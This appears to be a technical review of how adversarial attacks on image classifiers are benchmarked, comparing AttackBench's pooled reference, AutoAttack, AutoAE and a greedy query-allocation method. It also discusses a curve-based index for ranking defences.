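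The defence may also include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. A standard attack is designed only to cause a wrong answer, so the detector may reject every input the attack produces. Marro and Lombardi describe how an adapted attack broke MagNet, a defence based on a model of what genuine inputs look like. The attack searched for inputs that the classifier got wrong and MagNet accepted as genuine. A larger pool of standard attacks wouldn't have helped much, because none of them searches for such inputs.

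Earlier results suggest that this problem is common. Carlini and colleagues note that seven defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, had already been found vulnerable. Tjeng and colleagues mention other defences that were broken using loss functions written specifically for them.

The per-sample minimum can include an adapted attack like any other, but adding one can change the scores drastically. If the adapted attack breaks every input with a perturbation smaller than the smallest the general pool needed for any input, the cut-off falls below all the pool's distances, and even an attack that previously scored 1 drops to 0.

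### How far the benchmark's reply goes

AttackBench presents its reference as an empirical estimate and does not claim that it is the true minimum. Cinà and colleagues point out that the reference combines over 100 implementations, whereas earlier comparisons used far fewer attacks and didn't pool them. They plan to add gradient-free attacks, which they expect to require few changes to the rest of the benchmark.

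The paper accurately calls the reference empirical, and that is enough if the aim is only to compare the attacks in the pool. But it is inconsistent, because it also says that an attack with a global optimality of 1 finds the "minimal adversarial perturbations" for all inputs, which would be true only if the pool had found them. A reader who treats the reference curve as the model's actual robustness needs evidence of how close the reference is to those minimal perturbations.

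Adding more attacks to the pool does not necessarily bring the reference closer to the smallest possible perturbation. In Marro and Lombardi's experiments, removing both random noise and the fast gradient method left the average gap practically unchanged. By contrast, removing BB in a faster configuration on CIFAR-10 doubled the pool's gap from 2.04% to 4.08%, even though BB on its own overshot by 51%, more than any other attack except noise. BB starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and moves back towards the original image, so it probably finds examples that the other attacks miss. In AttackBench, FoolBox's version of BB succeeded on only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The benchmark may therefore gain little from one of its most distinctive methods, despite having over 100 implementations.

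The most direct way to address shared failure would be to add attacks that don't use gradients. They would rarely find small perturbations within the cap of 2,000 queries, but the reference doesn't need a cap. A benchmark could run them for much longer on a few hundred images, use their distances only to check the reference, and keep the cap for ranking. But a search without gradients may still do badly in thousands of dimensions, so if it didn't beat the pool, that would be only modest evidence that the reference is close to the minimum.

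Neither measure replaces an adapted attack, because someone has to study each new defence to design one. As another check, Carlini and colleagues suggest applying the defence to a network small enough for exact verification. They did this with adversarial training and compared the 35 cases in which the exact search finished on both the ordinary and the defended network. The average true minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, so the defence had made the network more robust and had not just made the attacks less effective, although the minimum shrank in 7 cases. The same experiment could test a reference. If the pool of attacks overshoots the true minimum by a few per cent on an ordinary small network but by a factor of five on the defended version, the defence is causing the pool to miss smaller adversarial perturbations, and there is little reason to trust the reference for the full-sized model.

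## Can a few attacks with a limited query budget replace the whole pool?

Under ℓ2, building a reference attack from the pool that Scionis and colleagues used can take up to 95,000 queries per image: 95 possible runs, counting every target class, restart and choice of loss, with up to 1,000 queries each. Few researchers will run that many queries for each new defence, so most use a small fixed set of attacks at one perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues instead looked for small sets of attacks whose results come close to those of the whole pool at every perturbation budget.

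### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The standard small set is AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model:

| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient towards any error | 100 iterations |
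| APGD with the difference of logits ratio | Follows the gradient towards each of nine wrong classes in turn | 9 × 100 iterations |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 9 × 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks finds an adversarial example within the budget. This is the same rule as the per-sample minimum, applied to four attacks at a single budget.

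The attacks differ on purpose, because each of them can fail badly on some models. These are the accuracies that they left on three of the CIFAR-10 defences Croce and Hein tested:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.5% | 79.3% | 93.8% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 89.5% | 40.0% | 2.1% |
| APGD with the difference of logits ratio | 0.0% | 32.3% | 0.5% |
| FAB | 0.0% | 79.3% | 58.1% |
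| Square Attack | 35.8% | 20.4% | 71.4% |
| All four together | 0.0% | 18.5% | 0.3% |

Cross-entropy can fail when a model is very confident. Multiplying all the class scores by a large number leaves the model's decisions unchanged but can make the gradient of this loss so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On one CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found that almost the whole gradient had vanished, and PGD became much stronger once they divided the class scores by a constant. The difference of logits ratio avoids this problem because a constant factor cancels out.

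AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of 49 defended models, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. On the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of a result that took 180 restarts of PGD. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one fixed perturbation budget per norm. It also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model, which is sometimes below AutoAttack's figure.

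The number of queries AutoAttack uses depends on the model, because it stops attacking an image once one of its attacks succeeds. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, it used about 190 queries per image on models that it broke completely and about 7,000 on a model that kept 71% accuracy. This implies that each surviving image takes nearly 10,000 queries.

### Adaptive Auto Attack and AutoAE

Images that survive the attacks take the most computation, so a tester can save a lot of it by giving up on them early. The method in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) sorts the images by their loss before each restart and drops a growing share of those that look hardest to attack. It also adapts the starting points. The first round pushes each image's class scores in random directions before attacking it, and later rounds favour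 the directions that led to successes.

On nearly 50 defences, Adaptive Auto Attack always found a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.1 points on average. It needed about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. (Scionis and colleagues use the similar name "Adaptive-AA" for a different method, which tunes the settings of attacks automatically.)

Dropping hard images makes sense at a single budget, where all that matters is how many images the attack can break. It would not work for a robustness curve, which needs a good distance for every image, including the hardest.

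Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated the choice of attacks in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their algorithm, AutoAE, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack and number of iterations that break the most additional images per iteration. They gave it 11 candidate attacks, a total limit of 1,000 iterations, and one model each for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. It selected four attacks for ℓ∞ and three for ℓ2.

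The two models ranked only 49th and 14th on their leaderboards at the time, but the selected attacks also worked on stronger defences. They did at least as well as AutoAttack and a rival automatic method in 44 of 45 cases, and set a new record for the lowest accuracy in 29. The improvements at the top of the leaderboard were small. For the first-ranked ℓ∞ defence, accuracy fell from 66.58% under AutoAttack to 66.53%.

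### What a fixed set at one budget cannot show

AutoAttack, Adaptive Auto Attack and AutoAE all estimate accuracy at one chosen budget, so their results don't show how a model does at other budgets or how close the attacks came to the best known results. Scionis and colleagues add that testers cannot use less computing time to get a rough answer from AutoAttack, or more to get a better one.

A tester can run AutoAttack at several perturbation budgets, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) does with 1,024 images per model. But each budget requires a separate run, because AutoAttack reports only whether it broke an image within the limit. FAB, one of its attacks, looks for the smallest perturbation, but the final accuracy doesn't use the distances it finds.

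Adding budgets would not help against a defence that needs an attack designed for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defences, even though the original papers had already tried to adapt their attacks to the defence. No single strategy worked against all 13, and they concluded that adapting attacks cannot be automated. A small set of attacks can therefore at best replace a general pool, but not an attack adapted to the defence.

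### Choosing attacks one step at a time

Scionis and colleagues treat choosing attacks as dividing a limited number of queries among individual runs, such as FMN from a particular random start or PDPGD aimed at the second most likely wrong class. Each run can receive any multiple of 100 queries from 0 to 1,000. Under ℓ2, the 95 runs with 11 levels each allow more than 10⁹⁸ allocations, too many to try them all.

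Any allocation has an optimality score. For each image, one takes the smallest distance that any of the runs found within its share of the queries, and then scores the resulting curve like that of a single attack. The algorithm tries to increase the mean score over a set of training models:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. List every possible increase in a single run's allocation that still fits the total budget.
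3. Divide the gain in mean score by the number of added queries.
4. Make the increase with the highest result and return to step 2. Stop when no increase fits or none improves the score.

If **q** is the current allocation and **q**′ is the allocation after raising run *r* from *q_r* to *q̂* queries, the quantity in step 3 is

$$g_{r,\hat q} = \frac{\bar{\xi}(\mathbf{q}') - \bar{\xi}(\mathbf{q})}{\hat q - q_r}$$

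Suppose raising one run from 300 to 500 queries would add 0.4 points, and starting another with 100 queries would add 0.3. The algorithm picks the second option because it adds 0.3 points per 100 queries, compared with 0.2 for the first. Comparing the options requires no new attacks, since the stored records already contain the best distance at each query level.

Two rules restrict the choice. A random restart can receive queries only if the attack's ordinary run is already in the set. A run aimed at one wrong class can't receive more queries than the run aimed at the next more likely class.

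The algorithm never takes queries away from a run, so its selections are nested. Scionis and colleagues recorded them at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and a tester who starts with the smallest set can later extend the same runs. In one of their examples, 4,000 queries were enough to reject a defence early. Nesting can also rule out the best set at some budgets, because the best set for 4,000 queries need not be part of the best one for 12,000.

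The largest sets use only three algorithms under each norm. Two of them have not appeared here before: Alma, which uses an augmented Lagrangian method to balance perturbation size against misclassification, and PDGD, a close relative of PDPGD. The table shows how the 12,000 queries are divided:

| Norm | Algorithms | Ordinary runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, PDPGD, FMN | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
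| ℓ1 | APGDmin, PDPGD, FMN | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | Alma, PDGD, APGDmin | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | FMN, PDPGD, APGDmin | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

Most of the queries go to rerunning an algorithm from a new starting point or with a new target. Within this pool, rerunning a good attack was usually more worthwhile than adding a different one.

### What the greedy choice guarantees

A greedy algorithm takes the best immediate step. This can easily go wrong, because a run that looks best by itself may turn out to be redundant later. A property of the optimality score limits this problem.

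As before, an attack's saving on an image is the cut-off ε0 minus the distance it found, or zero if that distance is beyond the cut-off. Let *s_r(x, q)* be the saving of run *r* on image *x* after *q* queries. The set uses the best run for each image, so its score on one model is

$$\xi(\mathbf{q}) = \frac{\sum_{x \in C} \max_r\, s_r(x, q_r)}{\sum_{x \in C} \left(\varepsilon_0 - d^*(x)\right)}$$

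The denominator comes from the reference and doesn't depend on the allocation. The numerator is the sum, over images, of the best saving any run achieves on that image. If the best saving on an image so far is *m*, a new run with saving *s* adds max(*s* − *m*, 0). Adding other runs first never lowers *m*, so it never raises the new run's contribution.

In the earlier example with three inputs and a cut-off of 6, attack A saves 5, 1 and 0, and attack B saves 3, 4 and 0. Adding B to an empty set gains 7 units. Adding B after A gains only 3, because A already saves more on the first input.

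This property of diminishing returns is called submodularity. It still holds after averaging over several models, because each model's score has it. It leads to a well-known guarantee when all items cost the same and the only limit is that we may choose *k* of them:

1. Adding all *k* items of the best possible set to the current one would at least close the gap between their scores.
2. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those items closes 1/*k* of the gap by itself. The greedy choice does at least as well.
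3. After *k* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)*ᵏ* of the best score, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

The greedy set therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

This guarantee does not transfer directly to the method of Scionis and colleagues, because the increases take different numbers of queries. Suppose the total budget is 1,000 queries. One run gains 2 points after 100 queries and then stops improving, while another gains 19 points, all on its 1,000th query. The first gains more points per query, but choosing it leaves too few queries for the second. The greedy set therefore gains 2 points when 19 were possible.

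In the actual method, no increase uses more than 1,000 queries and the total is at least 4,000, which limits how much the unequal query counts weaken the guarantee. If they were the only difference, a similar argument would still guarantee about 53% of the best score at 4,000 queries and 60% at 12,000. But the rules about restarts and targets also break the second step of the proof. If an attack's ordinary run adds nothing, the algorithm won't select it, and so can't reach a restart that would have added a lot.

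AutoAE has no such rules, and Liu, Peng and Tang prove the 63% guarantee for its success rate. To account for attacks that use different numbers of iterations, they compare AutoAE with the best set that has the same total number of iterations as AutoAE actually used, which may be less than the limit.

The results for the sets that Scionis and colleagues found are more informative than any such guarantee. The 12,000-query set does worst under ℓ1, where it averages 99.0% on the training models. No allocation can score above 100%, so even a perfect choice of runs could add only about one point on those models.

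### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues compared their sets with AutoAttack on the 13 defences that they had held out when choosing the attacks. They compared the optimality score, which covers the whole curve up to the cut-off, and accuracy at the budget where testers normally run AutoAttack. The table gives the results at 12,000 queries. AutoAttack's mean scores are calculated from the published scores for each model.

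| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean optimality of AutoAttack | 97.8 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| Mean optimality of the greedy set | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Models where the greedy set matches or beats AutoAttack's optimality | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Models where it matches or beats AutoAttack at the usual budget | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Mean advantage of the greedy set at the usual budget, in points of accuracy | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

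The evidence is strongest under ℓ2, where 4,000 queries were enough to match or beat AutoAttack at its usual budget on all 13 models, although AutoAttack used up to 7,006. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% and the largest greedy set reduced it to 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overstated the model's robust accuracy by almost five points.

Under ℓ∞, the greedy set has higher optimality than AutoAttack on most models, but at the usual budget it wins on one model, ties on four and loses on eight. The differences are small, and the largest loss is nine images out of 1,000. Still, AutoAttack never needed more than 6,691 queries on these models. A researcher who only wants ℓ∞ accuracy at the usual budget has little reason to switch from it.

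Scionis and colleagues point out that comparing at this budget favours AutoAttack, which works at a fixed budget, while the greedy algorithm was meant to do well over the whole curve. This reasonably explains small losses, but most published results use this budget.

Under the ℓ0 norm, the 12,000-query set scored between 98.1 and 99.8 on the held-out models. This comparison has no ℓ0 version of AutoAttack, so there is no outside competitor, and the scores only show how well this part of the pool reproduces the results of the whole pool.

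Nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same paper or software library as one of the training models. The test therefore shows that the selection carries over to other published defences of similar kinds, but it is weaker evidence about a defence that works in a new way.

### Is AutoAttack's score too low?

AutoAttack gives no distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to estimate its curve. They ran it on each model at ten budgets, nine chosen from percentiles of the reference distances and one at the usual value, and joined the resulting accuracies with straight lines. Where the true curve is convex, falling steeply and then flattening out, these lines lie above it, which inflates the estimated area and lowers AutoAttack's score. Where the curve is concave, the lines lie below it and raise the score.

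The error could be largest at the end of the curve. Suppose the reference breaks 90% of a model's inputs at budgets spread evenly from 0 to 1. It breaks another 9% just above 1, and the last 1% only at 4. AutoAttack finds exactly the same distances, so it should score 100%. Now suppose the highest tested budget is 1, where accuracy is 10%, and a straight line joins this point to zero at the cut-off of 4:

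| | True curve | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Area from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Area from 1 to 4 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Total area | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Optimality score | 100% | 96.5% |

In this constructed example, AutoAttack would lose 3.5 points without missing anything, more than its average deficit under any of the three norms. The real error depends on the shape of each curve and on how Scionis and colleagues handled the last stretch, which they don't describe. The error can't always be this large, because AutoAttack scored 99.99 on one held-out model under ℓ2.

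The results at the usual budget need no interpolation, so they help show where interpolation error might matter. Under ℓ2, they also favour the greedy set, so interpolation alone is unlikely to explain its lead. Under ℓ∞, the greedy set leads by only about 0.3 points of optimality and does slightly worse in the direct comparison, so interpolation could account for its whole lead.

Scionis and colleagues could check this by reading the greedy set's accuracy at the same ten budgets, joining those points with straight lines too, and comparing the two areas. Both curves would then contain the same kind of error, and the check would require no new attack runs. They could also report which method wins at each of the ten budgets.

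The greedy set saves queries more clearly when a tester wants the whole curve. If the nine percentiles are evenly spaced, accuracy under AutoAttack averages around 50% over the ten budgets. Each surviving image takes nearly 10,000 queries, so the ten runs together take very roughly 50,000 queries per image. The greedy set produces a finer curve with 12,000 queries per image.

### Does AutoAttack contribute to the reference?

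The reference pool does not include AutoAttack. It contains APGDmin, which is based on the same algorithm as two of AutoAttack's components, but it has no version of FAB or Square Attack. If AutoAttack finds a smaller perturbation than every attack in the pool, the reference distance does not change.

This matters less for the comparison than it might seem, even though the greedy sets come from the same pool as the reference. On a single model with a fixed cut-off, changing the reference can't reverse the order of two attacks. AutoAttack also gets credit for any smaller perturbations it finds, because its area is computed from its own curve. The counts of 13, 12 and 10 models could therefore change only if AutoAttack's results lowered the cut-off.

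The absolute scores are more vulnerable. A score of 99.6% means that the set recovers nearly everything this pool can find, and adding AutoAttack to the reference could lower it. AutoAttack would be easy to add, at least approximately. If it breaks an image at a perturbation budget of 3 and the pool's best distance is 4, the reference distance for that image should be at most 3.

Square Attack's absence also matters for anyone who wants to replace AutoAttack. Model 2 in the earlier table kept 32.3% accuracy under the best gradient-based attack but only 20.4% under Square Attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of gradient-based attacks does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients, so it would make sense to run a gradient-free attack alongside their sets.

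### Ranking defences by the whole curve

With a distance for every image, one can rank defences without choosing a budget. Scionis and colleagues do this by computing the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) with the 12,000-query sets. The index compares a model *f* with the reference defence, which they call the defence frontier:

$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}} \rho_f(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}} \rho_{\text{def}}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon} = \frac{\sum_x d(x; f)}{\sum_x \max_{g}\, d(x; g)}$$

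Here *d(x; f)* is the smallest distance that the attacks found for image *x* on model *f*, and *g* runs over all the defences in the comparison. The upper limit ε_def is the budget at which the reference defence reaches zero accuracy. Every model's curve has reached zero by then, so the area under each curve is a mean distance.

The denominator is the same for every model, so ranking defences by this index is the same as ranking them by mean distance. A new defence can lower the scores of the others by raising the denominator, but it can't change their order. In this respect the index is more stable than the optimality score for attacks, where a new attack can move the cut-off and reverse a ranking.

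The index depends heavily on the norm, as these four CIFAR-10 defences show:

| Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (model C16) | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |
| ℓ1 (model C8) | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| ℓ2 (model C11) | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| ℓ∞ (model C6) | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |

Each of these models ranks first out of 20 under the norm it was trained on. C6 drops to 16th under ℓ2, and C8 drops to 16th under ℓ∞. RobustBench's leaderboards cover ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so they would not show C6's weakness to the sparse changes that ℓ0 and ℓ1 measure.

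More queries rarely changed the ranking, which was identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. The scores can move in either direction, even though extra queries can only lower a model's curve. Under ℓ0, one defence's score rose from 60.8 to 64.6 because the extra queries reduced its area by a smaller proportion than the reference defence's.

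Scionis and colleagues present the index as a remedy for crossing curves, which make the order of defences depend on the chosen budget. The index gives a single order by weighting all budgets equally. An image that withstands a perturbation of size 3 therefore contributes as much as six images that each withstand 0.5, so a model can get a high score from its robustness at budgets far above the usual one.

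Model C19 is far more accurate than C9 at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but C9 does better at larger budgets and scores slightly higher on the index (60.4 against 59.5). A user who expects perturbations of size 0.5 should still prefer C19.
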